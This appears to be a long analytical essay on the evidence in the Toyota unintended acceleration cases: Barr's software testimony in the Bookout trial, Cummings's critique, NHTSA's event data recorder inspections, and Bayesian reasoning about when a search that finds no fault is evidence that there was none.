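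Koopman explained the design problem to the jury, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). Engineers divide a safety-critical system into fault containment regions, which are parts separated so that a fault in one cannot damage another. A processor cannot reliably check its own calculations, because a fault that corrupts a calculation may also corrupt the check. Toyota's car had two chips, but both pedal signals entered through a single converter on the monitor chip. Koopman therefore counted the two chips as one region, in which one fault could defeat the whole system.

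He added that NASA's report had classified the design as a "simplex" system with a monitor. According to a 2001 paper that NASA cited for this term, such a system shuts down safely after most failures but not all. Koopman concluded that the design was defective. His argument applies to every car with this design, including those that never accelerate by themselves, so it cannot show what happened to Bookout's.

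### What the car tests showed

Engineers working for the plaintiffs tested the theory on 2005 and 2008 Camrys by deliberately stopping tasks. According to *Embedded Expert* (2013), a press article on the trial, Barr said that tests on a dynamometer, which lets a car drive on rollers, had revealed gaps in the fail-safes.

In one test, the cruise control was accelerating the car back to 68 miles an hour when the engineers stopped Task X. Task X also detects when the car reaches the set speed, so the car kept accelerating to more than 90. No fail-safe acted for 30 seconds, until the driver pressed the brake. In another test, the driver was holding down both pedals at about 45 miles an hour when Task X stopped. The accelerator no longer affected the speed, and the throttle stayed open for more than 30 seconds, until the driver took his foot completely off the brake.

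Barr's slides also list what happened when each of the 24 tasks stopped, based partly on tests by Toyota's own software expert. For 15 tasks, no fail-safe responded in at least one test. The watchdog caused a reset for only one task. These results are strong evidence that the protections had gaps, regardless of anyone's opinion of Toyota's programming style.

But the engineers stopped the tasks deliberately, a technique called fault injection. It shows what happens after a task stops, but cannot show that a task ever stops in normal driving. Barr argued that a task could stop in normal driving. He told the jury that the software contained six kinds of defect that can corrupt memory, including stack overflows, invalid pointers (references to the wrong place in memory) and race conditions, in which two tasks interfere with each other's data. He did not demonstrate that any of these defects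 had cleared Task X's bit in a car.

Koopman estimated that 430,000 Camrys, about one year's production, would have about 31 dangerous hardware faults a year, or one every 12 days, if each car ran for an hour a day. He assumed that a chip has one fault in every 100,000 hours and that 2 per cent of faults are dangerous. The estimate makes it hard to argue that such faults never happen. But it covers all dangerous faults in a chip, and Koopman did not work out what share of them would stop Task X while the throttle was open.

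### Why Barr blamed the software for this crash

Barr acknowledged that he could not identify "with 100% certainty" which software defects were responsible. He blamed this partly on Toyota, whose design kept no record of such malfunctions. He thought Task X had more likely than not stopped, possibly along with other tasks.

He reached this conclusion largely by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem with the car, and photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. There was also testimony that Bookout had been alert and using the brakes.

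The stopping distance is evidence that the throttle was open, but a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake also opens it. The inspections and photographs do not distinguish between software and pedal misapplication either. The answer depended on whether Bookout had her foot on the brake. Barr assumed that she did, which would make an electronic cause much more plausible, but his analysis of the code could not confirm that assumption.

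### The brake echo check

The most detailed public criticism of this theory came from David Cummings, a software engineer. He concluded in a peer-reviewed article in 2016 that Barr's account of the accident was not credible, and he defended that article in *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (Cummings, 2017). He had read Barr's testimony and slides but had never seen Toyota's code. After he reviewed the trial materials, several carmakers hired his company.

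According to Cummings, the main version of the theory requires three things. Memory corruption must stop Task X, the throttle command must be large at that moment, and the brake echo check must then fail. This check runs on the monitor chip, so it still works when Task X has stopped. It should detect the problem and return the throttle to idle about 200 milliseconds after the driver presses or releases the brake, then stall the engine about three seconds later. With the throttle at idle, the brakes can stop the car.

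Barr agreed under questioning that Bookout had slowed down for the exit and that the unintended acceleration began somewhere on the ramp. Bookout had testified that she used the brake to slow down, so the throttle was probably at idle shortly before the acceleration began. Cummings considered every place her foot could have been when Task X stopped, leaving out pedal mistakes because Barr had assumed there were none.

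| Foot position when Task X stopped | Throttle command | What should happen when she brakes |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Open | The brake echo check returns the throttle to idle, and the car stops |
| On the brake | Idle, because Task X had responded when she released the accelerator | The brakes stop the car without any help from the check |
| On neither pedal | Idle, unless Task X stopped within milliseconds of her releasing the accelerator | The brakes stop the car, with help from the check in the rare exception |

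The second row undermines one of the plaintiffs' main points. Barr and Koopman both stressed that if the driver's foot is already on the brake when Task X stops, the check does nothing until the foot comes off completely, so a driver who pumps the brake without fully releasing it might never trigger the check. The test with both pedals confirmed this. But a driver who moves from the accelerator to the brake while Task X is still running gives it time to close the throttle. If the movement takes a quarter of a second, Task X runs about 30 times on the way. The throttle command then freezes at idle when Task X stops, so the inactive check doesn't matter.

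Neither of the two car tests reproduced Bookout's situation. One test used cruise control, which she was not using. In the other, the driver pressed both the brake and the accelerator, but under Barr's theory, Bookout was not pressing the accelerator.

At trial, Barr replied that the brake echo check was not fully reliable. He said his written report gave several reasons, but he did not name any of them in his testimony. He conceded that the check had worked in the tests so far when a driver moved from the accelerator to the brake, but argued that a few tests could not cover everything the car might do. That is a fair warning about testing, but it is not evidence that the check failed on the one occasion his theory requires.

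### A second corruption

Barr had another version in which the throttle is at idle when Task X stops. A second memory corruption then changes the throttle command to a large value, which remains because Task X is no longer recalculating the command. If Bookout was already pumping the brake without fully releasing it, the check would not have acted. This fits a description Barr quoted, that the car "sped up when brakes were pumped".

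Cummings's argument about foot position does not apply to this version, so he argued that it was improbable. Each corruption would be very rare, and if the two were independent, the pair would be extremely rare. Barr had told the jury that memory corruptions are "like ricocheting bullets", so one could lead to another. Cummings objected that Barr had not identified a bug that could do this and had given no evidence that the two values were close together in memory.

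The objection is convincing for two independent corruptions but less so for a single corruption that spreads, because a bug that writes to the wrong part of memory can damage several values at once. Cummings thought it reasonable to treat a spreading corruption as very improbable because Barr had given no evidence for it. But without evidence, the probability is unknown, and the car kept no record that could have supplied any. Crashes like Bookout's are rare, so every explanation was improbable beforehand, including a driver confusing the pedals. Cummings and Barr were disagreeing about which improbable event was more likely, and neither had figures that could settle it.

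Barr still had to give a reason to prefer his explanation. He could describe a sequence of events that would produce the crash, but he could not identify a bug that would start it.

### Does bad code make a software cause more likely?

Much of the testimony concerned the quality of Toyota's code. MISRA C is the car industry's set of rules for using the programming language C safely. NASA's engineers had checked the code against 35 of these rules and found 7,134 violations, and Barr checked it against the full set and found more than 80,000. He also found 67 functions complex enough to be classed as untestable on a common measure. One of them calculated the throttle angle, and Koopman reports that it was 1,300 lines long and that there was no plan for testing it on its own. According to Barr, Toyota did not track bugs systematically or review its code adequately.

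Cummings describes readers who accepted his criticism of the accident theory but still thought that software this bad must have caused the crash. He rightly rejects this inference. Nearly all large programs contain bugs, and most bugs have nothing to do with any particular accident. Poor code makes a dangerous bug more likely, but showing that a bug caused this crash also requires evidence that it could open the throttle and that it did so on the exit ramp. A Toyota engineer made a similar distinction in his deposition, saying that there would always be bugs and that the issue was whether a bug was "an important material bug".

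Cummings also doubts that Toyota's code was unusually poor. Koopman had told the jury that global variables, which any part of a program can change, "are evil", and that the ideal number is zero. Toyota's code had more than 10,000. Cummings found at least 68 in 8,552 lines of Ballista, a software project Koopman had led at his university. At that rate, there would be about 7,950 in a million lines, the size given for Toyota's code at the trial.

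This shows that Koopman's ideal of zero was stricter than his own group's practice. The comparison with Toyota depends on how one counts lines. NASA's engineers put the Camry's main software at somewhat under 300,000 lines excluding comments, and at that size Toyota's rate would be about five times Ballista's. Also, Ballista did not control a car. The argument weakens the claim that the number of global variables proves the code was unsafe, but it does not show that Toyota's programming was ordinary.

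### Barr's answer to the regulator

In 2014 the owner of a 2010 Corolla asked the regulator, NHTSA, to investigate low-speed surges after his wife's car hit a parked vehicle. He cited Barr's findings among his reasons. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) refused the request because the agency had limited resources and considered an investigation unlikely to lead to an order to fix a safety defect. The Safety Record's *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, an article hostile to the agency, reports that NHTSA's investigators called Barr's theories unproven and noted that the theories concerned a different car with a different electronic system.

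Barr told The Safety Record that his team had examined more source code than NASA had, for more models and in greater depth. He said the team had found defects that NASA's engineers were specifically worried about but had lacked the time to find. He also said that tests on two production cars confirmed that software malfunctions "can explain at least some" reports of sudden acceleration. He had tried to contact the agency's investigators, but none had replied. As far as he knew, nobody at NHTSA or NASA had read his report, which contained more than 500 pages of facts and analysis.

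If so, that was a serious omission by the agency. Barr had new information about the study it was relying on, and the agency could have checked whether error correction was missing without accepting anything else he said. But his claim about the tests goes further than they support. They show that a stopped task can produce behaviour like that described in some complaints. Whether it explains any of them depends on whether tasks stop on the road, which the tests did not address.

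Barr's report might contain the missing evidence, such as why the brake echo check could fail. But Barr said he did not think anyone could find the report outside the court system. Cummings therefore criticized the case Barr made in public, and might have missed better arguments in the report. In his slides, Barr asserts that Toyota's expert had not rebutted the report's chapters on the operating system, software bugs, memory protections and several other subjects. The expert did dispute Barr's conclusion. According to Koopman's summary, the expert's position was that no realistic fault explained Bookout's crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

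The car tests contradict the general claim about fail-safes, unless one regards a stopped task as unrealistic, but they do not contradict the narrower claim about Bookout's crash. NASA's search was weaker than it had seemed, and Barr showed that a single stopped task could defeat several protections at once. After his testimony, nobody could reasonably cite NASA's report as proof that the software could not cause such a crash. But the public evidence does not show that it caused Bookout's. The main version of the theory requires an unexplained failure of the brake echo check, and the alternative requires a second corruption that Barr could not trace to any bug.

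The jurors may still have had grounds for their verdict. They heard from witnesses about Bookout's driving, and if they believed that she had been braking, they may have found a software malfunction more likely than any other remaining explanation. In that case, the testimony about whether she braked supported the verdict more than the analysis of the code did.

### The 2014 criminal settlement was about mats and pedals

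In March 2014, five months after the verdict, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation by the US Department of Justice. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years in return for the payment and an independent review of the company's safety processes. The statement of facts accuses Toyota of misleading consumers about "two safety-related issues", each of which caused a type of unintended acceleration. Koopman, who had testified against Toyota, states that the case related only to floor mats and sticking accelerator pedals. The payment was not a penalty for defective software, although people sometimes describe it as one.

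The settlement shows that Toyota misled the public about two mechanical causes of unintended acceleration. That is a reason to be cautious about the company's statements on the electronics, but it is not evidence of a software fault.

An earlier settlement is easier to mistake for a finding about software because it included a software update. In December 2012, Toyota agreed to pay $1.6 billion to owners of cars from model years 2002 to 2010, who had sued for breach of warranty and other economic losses. Toyota denied the claims but agreed to update some recent models so that the brake could override the accelerator. The update doesn't show that software caused a crash, because a brake override also helps when a floor mat traps the pedal.

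The $1.2 billion had nothing to do with software, and no court ruled on the claims behind the $1.6 billion. Toyota also settled more than 250 death or injury cases after the Oklahoma verdict, according to The Safety Record, so no jury weighed the software evidence in those cases. Later accounts still often treat the cause as established. *Not To Pick On Toyota* (2019), a blog post recommending Koopman's lecture, refers to the "multi-billion dollar costs" of the problems he describes and lists the Toyota deaths among the failures that better software processes could have prevented.

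## What can recorders and physical traces show about who or what acted?

The Bookout jurors had to decide which pedal the driver had pressed without any record of it. When such a record exists, investigators can use it to clear the software by showing that something else caused the harm. This is stronger than searching the code, because a search can miss a fault. If the record shows that the driver was pressing the accelerator to the floor, that explains the acceleration whatever faults the code contains.

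A Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Finding another cause clears the machine only if that cause fully explains the harm. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver of a Model S was using Autopilot in 2019 when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour, hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver's inattention explains why he did not brake, but it does not settle whether the car should have braked. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. The case was on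 appeal in July 2026, when *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported that three state attorneys general had asked the court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages.

### Brakes that failed without a trace

Before cars stored data about their drivers, investigators had to infer which pedal a driver had pressed. The best-known version of that inference comes from a US government study nicknamed the Silver Book. Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, studied cars that had reportedly shot forward from a standstill or a crawl while the brakes seemed to do nothing. They reasoned by elimination:

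1. An engine needs a wide-open throttle to produce high power. In cars of that time, only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open it that far, although a jammed part or a floor mat could hold it open.
2. Jammed parts and floor mats leave evidence. Cruise controls passed extensive tests, and in nearly all recent designs two independent parts would have to fail at once to open the throttle without leaving clear signs.
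3. Failed brakes leave physical damage, but investigators had found it in only a handful of thousands of reported cases. The engineers could find no plausible way for brakes to fail completely and then recover.
4. Where nothing pointed to a stuck throttle or a cruise-control malfunction, the "inescapable conclusion" was that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or along with it.

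The third step relies on the absence of physical traces that a brake failure would almost certainly have left. Pollard and Sussman accepted that an intermittent electronic failure, by contrast, might leave very little physical evidence, and assumed instead that engineers could reproduce it in tests. This assumption is weaker because engineers may not know which conditions to recreate.

The study also had some positive evidence of pedal errors. When an experimenter suddenly raised an Audi's idle speed, one of 32 drivers pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. Audis fitted with a lock that kept the gear lever in Park until the driver pressed the brake drew about 60 per cent fewer complaints than Audis without one. The lock does not repair the engine, so the difference suggests that many drivers had been pressing the wrong pedal. This is not proof, because a driver whose foot is already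 on the brake can also more easily hold a car that surges.

The inference works best for a car that starts from rest or moves slowly. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* judged it valid in those cases because the brakes work independently of the throttle and can overpower the engine. At higher speeds, a driver may brake repeatedly against an open throttle until the brakes lose vacuum assistance and overheat. The committee considered pedal misapplication improbable when investigators confirm severe brake damage, or when the brakes weakened gradually during a long struggle. A fatal Lexus crash near San Diego in 2009 showed evidence of such a struggle, and investigators found a floor mat under the accelerator.

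One of the study's premises no longer holds in cars with electronic throttles, because a computer can open the valve. The argument about the brakes still holds, but it shows only that the driver did not brake effectively. If a throttle opened by itself and the driver froze, the brakes would be undamaged too. *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (Belt, 2025) rejects the 1989 conclusion altogether and disputes its reasoning about the brakes. That reasoning is the right part to challenge, because the case against the drivers' accounts depends on it.

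### The 58 inspections

Event data recorders gave investigators a more direct way to check what drivers had done. In a Toyota, the recorder is part of the airbag computer. About once a second, it samples the car's speed, the engine speed, the voltage from one accelerator pedal sensor and the state of the brake-light switch (on or off). It saves roughly the last five seconds only if it detects an impact.

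NHTSA (2011) used these recorders to study crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. Between March and August 2010, its staff inspected 58 Toyota and Lexus cars. The sample included Camrys and several other models, such as the RAV4 and Corolla, although the National Academies committee describes all the cars as Camrys.

Six inspections produced no usable data. The investigators decided that another 12 crashes did not involve unintended acceleration. Several of these cars had run off the road with little or no acceleration and no significant braking. In another of the 12 crashes, the driver had told police that the accelerator stuck, but the data showed that the pedal was released, the car braked hard and the engine slowed to idle.

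That left 40 crashes. The investigators attributed one to a floor mat and 39 to pedal misapplication. In 29 of the 39, the brake switch was off in every sample. In six more, it came on only in the last second or at impact. In 35, the accelerator signal showed sustained or increasing pressure.

The floor-mat case is a useful check on the method because the data supported the driver. He said he had braked on a motorway exit, at one point with both feet, and the brake was on in every sample. The accelerator voltage stayed almost constant at about 2.9 volts, well above its resting value of 0.78, until the final impact. Inspectors then found dirt patterns on the carpeted mat where a second mat had lain on top of it, and used them to recreate the trapped pedal.

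One of the 39 attributions looks less secure than the rest. A driver leaving a parking garage said they had put both feet on the brake. The brake was on in two of the six samples, and the car slowed by about 6 miles an hour before speeding up again. The accelerator signal was exactly 3.36 volts throughout, which resembles the steady signal from the trapped pedal. The investigators noticed this, but extra checks on the circuits found nothing abnormal, and they classified the crash as pedal misapplication.

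### Does the selection limit the result?

The inspections were not a random sample. Police, insurers, journalists and Toyota itself supplied some of the cases, and just under half came from complaints to NHTSA. The agency's account of how it narrowed down the complaints shows how few cars qualified:

| Filter | Complaints left |
|---|---|
| Keywords suggesting unintended acceleration | 6,687 |
| Toyota with a recorder that stores data from before a crash | 2,203 |
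| The car crashed | 579 |
| Recent enough for fresh evidence | 114 |
| Inspected | 22 |

Some of these filters probably introduced little bias. The investigators did not inspect 92 recent cases, 39 of them because the cars were too far away and 25 because the programme was ending. There is no obvious reason why software faults would be less common in remote places.

A more important limit is that the study included only crashes, so it would have missed any incident in which an electronic fault made a car surge and the driver stopped it with the brakes. The study also contained no 2005 Camry, the model whose software NASA had examined and which Bookout was driving, because Camrys built before the 2007 model year did not store data from before a crash.

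The sample was also small. Even if the 40 crashes had been chosen at random, finding no electronic cause among them would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with electronic faults causing up to about 7 per cent of similar crashes. That would be about 40 of the 579 crash complaints. The study is therefore good evidence that pedal errors were common, but weak evidence that electronic faults never caused a crash.

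A biased sample is a poor guide to how common each cause is, but each record in it can still be good evidence about its own crash. Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota*, an article by a firm critical of both the company and the regulator, goes too far in arguing that no experienced investigator could conclude anything from a convenience sample.

The drivers' ages provide some evidence against a software fault, independent of the recorders. Of the 39 drivers, 24 were 65 or older, a much larger share than among Camry owners generally. A software fault would not occur more often in cars driven by older people. But older drivers might be less able to stop a surging car, and since the study included only cars that crashed, that could also explain their larger share.

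### The Ruginis crash

A record can also appear to clear the driver. In June 2014 Kathy Ruginis was parking her 2010 Corolla in Bristol, Rhode Island, when it hit a parked Jeep. She said the car accelerated when she braked. Her husband Robert, an electrical engineer, filed the petition in which he cited Barr's findings. His main evidence was the data from the car's recorder, which NHTSA later published.

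| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Brake | Accelerator (volts) | Engine (rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 800 |
| 3.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 800 |
| 2.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.86 | 800 |
| 1.8 | 3.7 | Off | 0.78 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | Off | 0.78 | 800 |
| 0 | 7.5 | On | 0.78 | 1,600 |

The last row seems to show a runaway car. The brake is on and the accelerator is at rest, yet the car's speed and engine speed have both doubled in under two seconds.

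But the values in a row do not all describe the same moment. The brake signal updates instantly. In this model the other three values update only about every half-second, and the recorder stores the last value it received for each. The final row therefore combines a current brake reading with speeds that could be half a second old, so the car may have gained speed before the driver touched the brake.

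The same delay can hide a press of the accelerator. The last two pedal readings came from moments half a second to one second apart, depending on when the updates fell. If the driver pressed and released the accelerator between those moments, both readings would be 0.78 volts.

Rounding can also exaggerate the change. The recorder rounds engine speed down to a multiple of 400, so the true values could have been 1,199 and 1,600. But the car did accelerate, because rounding cannot explain the whole rise in its recorded speed.

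NHTSA obtained the Corolla and drove it for more than 2,000 miles without seeing any unusual throttle behaviour. The brakes could hold the car still at full throttle with less than 20 pounds of force on the brake pedal, and could stop it within three feet from the recorded speeds. The engineers also confirmed in tests that a short, quick press of the accelerator could produce those speeds and leave no trace in the record's pedal column.

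These tests show only that a hidden press was possible. A recorder can miss such a press more easily than an unnamed recorder expert suggested when telling Safety Research & Strategies that the chance was remote. In NHTSA's *Supplemental Report, DP14-003, EDR Examples*, another 2010 Corolla was already speeding up one second before impact while its stored pedal value was still at rest. In the next sample, the pedal was on the floor. If that car had hit something slightly sooner, its record would have looked much like the Ruginis one.

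NHTSA attributes the mismatch in that second record to the delay in the pedal reading. The data would also fit an engine surge that startled the driver into pressing the wrong pedal, which the government's engineers had suspected happened to some Audi drivers. A recorder that updates every half second cannot show whether the surge or the pedal press came first.

For the Ruginis crash, the record is hard to reconcile with steady braking while the car sped up, because the brake was off 0.8 seconds before impact, when the car was less than a car's length from the Jeep. The record cannot rule out that the throttle opened by itself for a moment before she braked. A pedal error is the more likely explanation because of other evidence, namely the tests of the car and how often drivers make this mistake. In North Carolina police records, drivers admitted to it in 2,411 crashes between 2004 and 2008,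 which would correspond to more than 16,000 a year nationally. When NHTSA refused the petition, it added that the refusal was not a finding that no defect existed.

### When the gaps count against the driver

A recorder that can miss a press of the accelerator can also miss a press of the brake, so it would be unfair to point to these gaps only when the record supports the driver.

The brake signal updates instantly, but these recorders sample it only once a second, so they can miss a short press. A press lasting 0.3 seconds would fall between two samples about seven times in ten, while one lasting more than a second should appear in at least one sample. A row of "off" readings is therefore strong evidence against a driver's claim to have held the brake down for more than a second, but weak evidence against a claim to have tapped it briefly.

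Many drivers described braking for longer than a tap. One Corolla driver said that she kept pressing the brake while the car broke through a chain barrier, crossed a road and hit a building. The car's recorder showed the brake off in every sample and the accelerator close to the floor in the last four. Investigators should also compare recorded numbers with what a car can physically do. In this record, the speed rose from 25 to 47 miles an hour in the final second, an acceleration of about 1 g, which an ordinary Corolla can't reach. The speed comes from sensors on the front wheels, which had probably lost their grip.

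These drivers may have believed what they said. Pollard and Sussman suggest that in an emergency people may remember the movement they intended rather than the one they made. Witnesses can also be mistaken. One husband reported seeing his wife's foot on the brake just before their Corolla hit a house. According to the recorder, which in that newer model sampled twice a second, she never touched the brake and pressed the accelerator to the floor. NHTSA's staff photographed the view from the passenger seat and found it difficult to tell which pedal a driver's foot was on.

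### A recorder can repeat the computer's mistake

A recorder is most useful when its information comes from outside the system under suspicion. Toyota's recorder is in a separate computer, but it copies values that other computers send over the car's internal network instead of measuring the driver's foot movements directly.

In the double pedal fault that NASA studied, the recorder would store the same false voltage that opened the throttle, so the record would look as if the driver had pressed the pedal. In principle, memory corruption of the kind Barr described could also change the pedal value before the recorder received it.

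NHTSA tested the recorders on a track and compared their brake, pedal and speed data with measurements from its own instruments. Such tests can show that a recorder stores signals correctly when the car is working properly, but not what it would store if the pedal sensor gave a wrong reading.

The brake data are more independent, because the brake signal travels by a different path from the pedal, engine and speed data. If a driver was holding the brake down in one of the 29 crashes with no recorded braking, the brake switch or its signal must have failed, and the brakes must have failed to stop the car, at the same time as the throttle opened. That combination is very improbable in one crash, let alone 29. But if a driver never braked, investigators cannot use the brake data to tell a real press of the accelerator from a false signal. They then have to examine the pedal and its wiring, and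 look for a fault code or a physical defect.

### When the manufacturer holds the evidence

According to Toyota, only one device in North America could read its recorders until early 2010, and it was a prototype. NHTSA could not retrieve the data itself until Toyota supplied it with ten readers that spring. In May, Toyota (2010) announced that it had 150 readers in the region.

Toyota's view of the data also changed. In February 2010 a company spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the device was experimental and not reliable for reconstructing accidents. Safety Research & Strategies points out that by 2012 Toyota was publishing technical papers that found the data accurate. Better software and more testing could justify this change, but a driver who relied on the data in 2010 would have faced an objection that Toyota later dropped.

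The software that translates a record can affect what the record appears to show. One of the 58 crashes involved a 2009 Camry that drove into a hair salon. The first version of Toyota's software showed the accelerator pedal voltage only as "off", "middle" or "full", and gave "off" for every sample except one. An updated version displayed the actual voltages, which revealed small presses earlier in the record. In 2015 another car owner, Gopal Raghavan, used the first version's output to argue that the engine had sped up while nobody was touching the accelerator. NHTSA could correct him because it had read the recorder again with the newer software.

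By the time of the Ruginis crash, investigators could use a commercial reader made by Bosch, but Toyota still chose what to tell the owners. Its staff downloaded the Corolla's data in June 2014, but according to Safety Research & Strategies, the letter rejecting the couple's claim two weeks later did not mention the recorder. Robert Ruginis said a company representative told him that Toyota had ignored the readout when it concluded that the car had no defect. Toyota later argued that the data supported its conclusion.

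Disputes over access also involve company test records. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a lawsuit by a family whose 19-year-old daughter died. The family claims that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of tests in which objects struck the underside of its cars, and has asked a Florida court to impose a penalty that would end the case.

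## When is failing to find a fault evidence that there was none?

After many accidents, investigators can't determine the cause from a recorder or physical trace, and have only a search that found no fault. NASA's study of Toyota's throttle software ended this way. The value of such a result depends mainly on the detection probability, which is the chance that the investigation would have found a fault if one had caused the harm.

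### The arithmetic of a clean search

Suppose software caused 100 of 1,000 similar crashes, and investigators examine the software after every crash. When software is the cause, they detect it 60 per cent of the time, and they never blame it wrongly. They therefore identify 60 of the 100 software-caused crashes and miss 40. They also find no software cause in the other 900, which brings the total with no software cause found to 940. Software caused 40 of those 940 crashes, or about 4 per cent.

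Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer for a single crash. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that software caused the harm, and let *d* be the detection probability. A search can come back clean in two ways:

- Software caused the harm and the investigators missed it. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *d*).
- Software did not cause the harm. The probability of this is 1 − *p*, and without false alarms the search is then certain to be clean.

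The probability that software was the cause, given a clean search, is the first of these divided by their sum:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the probability of a fault before the search, *p*, is 0.10. If the search has a 0.6 chance, *d*, of finding a fault that exists, then finding none lowers the probability of a fault to 0.04 divided by 0.94, or about 4 per cent. If *d* is only 0.1, the probability falls to 0.09 divided by 0.99, or about 9 per cent.

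| Detection probability | Chance of a software cause after a clean search, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 1% |

A search that finds no fault lowers the probability that software caused the harm whenever *d* is above zero, but only slightly when *d* is small. The result also depends on the starting probability. After a search that detects 90 per cent of software causes, the remaining chance that software was the cause is 1 per cent in one column and 9 per cent in the other.

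The rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A clean search multiplies the odds of a software cause by 1 − *d*. If investigators sometimes raise false alarms, with probability *f*, the multiplier becomes (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). When *d* and *f* are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the search result is not evidence either way.

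The detection probability is also an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the electronics were at fault, split equally between wiring faults, which a search would find 90 per cent of the time, and timing bugs, which it would find 10 per cent of the time. After a clean search, the chance of a wiring fault falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, but the chance of a timing bug falls only to about 4.7 per cent. Nearly all the remaining suspicion is now on the kind of fault that the search was bad at finding. NASA's evidence was uneven in this way, because warranty records could reveal pedal faults but not software bugs.

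### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined it in 2009 using the law of likelihood, the principle that an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable. If finding something would support a hypothesis, then searching for it and not finding it must count against that hypothesis, at least a little. Sober's main example was a fossil intermediate in form between two species. Finding one supports the view that the species share an ancestor, so a dig that finds none is evidence against that view. But it is weak evidence, because an animal can easily leave no fossil, or leave one that nobody digs up. Sober therefore read the slogan charitably, as meaning that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

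*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives two conditions for treating a clean search as evidence. Someone must have looked, and the evidence must have been more likely to turn up if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. The absence of bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear has visited, but not if a friend who covers up bear tracks is staying there. A software fault can likewise keep evidence of itself from being recorded. The task that Barr blamed for the Bookout crash also stored most of the car's trouble codes, so a missing code is weak evidence that the task kept running.

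*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) rightly warns medical researchers against calling a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins. Its researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5 per cent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

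That trial had a detection probability of 5 per cent. At the usual significance threshold, a trial of two identical treatments also produces a "significant" difference about 5 per cent of the time. So *d* and *f* were about equal, and the negative result was no evidence either way.

Such mistakes can do harm. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five showed a significant benefit, but the combined results showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 per cent. Doctors were slow to recognise the value of the main drug, streptokinase, because most of the trials had seemed to show no benefit.

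### When nobody knows the detection probability

Investigators often have no agreed way to find the value of *d* that the formula requires. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, uses this problem to defend the slogan in a different way. To judge how strongly a failed fossil hunt counts against the existence of an intermediate form, one must know how likely the hunt was to fail if the form had existed. That depends on where the animal lived, how its remains might have fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. They can agree that the failed hunt makes the form's existence less probable but disagree about whether it does so a lot or hardly at all. Strevens argues that such evidence is subjective, and interprets the slogan as saying that absence of evidence is not *objective*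 evidence of absence.

A successful search is conclusive however unlikely it was to succeed, because nobody can find a fossil of a form that never existed. Likewise, if NASA's engineers had found a bug that opened the throttle and reproduced it in a car, we could accept that the bug existed without knowing how thorough their search was. They found no such bug, so the thoroughness of their search matters a great deal.

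Strevens admits that this reading of the slogan may go too far, since it implies that no fruitless search could count as scientific evidence unless it was complete. Investigators who can't settle on one value for *d* can still state a range and calculate the probability of a software fault at each end. If experts agree that this probability was 10 per cent before the search but put *d* anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, then finding nothing lowers it to between 1 and 9 per cent. That range may be precise enough for deciding whether to blame the software for one crash, but too wide for deciding whether a million cars are safe.

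Sober also argued that finding an intermediate fossil supports common ancestry far more than failing to find one counts against it. A weak software search has the same imbalance. If *d* is 0.1 and the search raises a false alarm one time in 1,000, a reported fault multiplies the odds of a software cause by 100, while a clean search multiplies them by about 0.9.

In *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, Nunley accepts common ancestry but objects that Sober's argument misses the most serious challenge from the fossil record, particularly to the view that species changed gradually. Comparing one find with one gap can mislead when there are many gaps, because weak evidence accumulates. Fifty clean searches, each with a detection probability of only 0.05, would cut the odds of a fault to about a thirteenth of their starting value, but only if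 the searches are independent.

### Searches that share a blind spot

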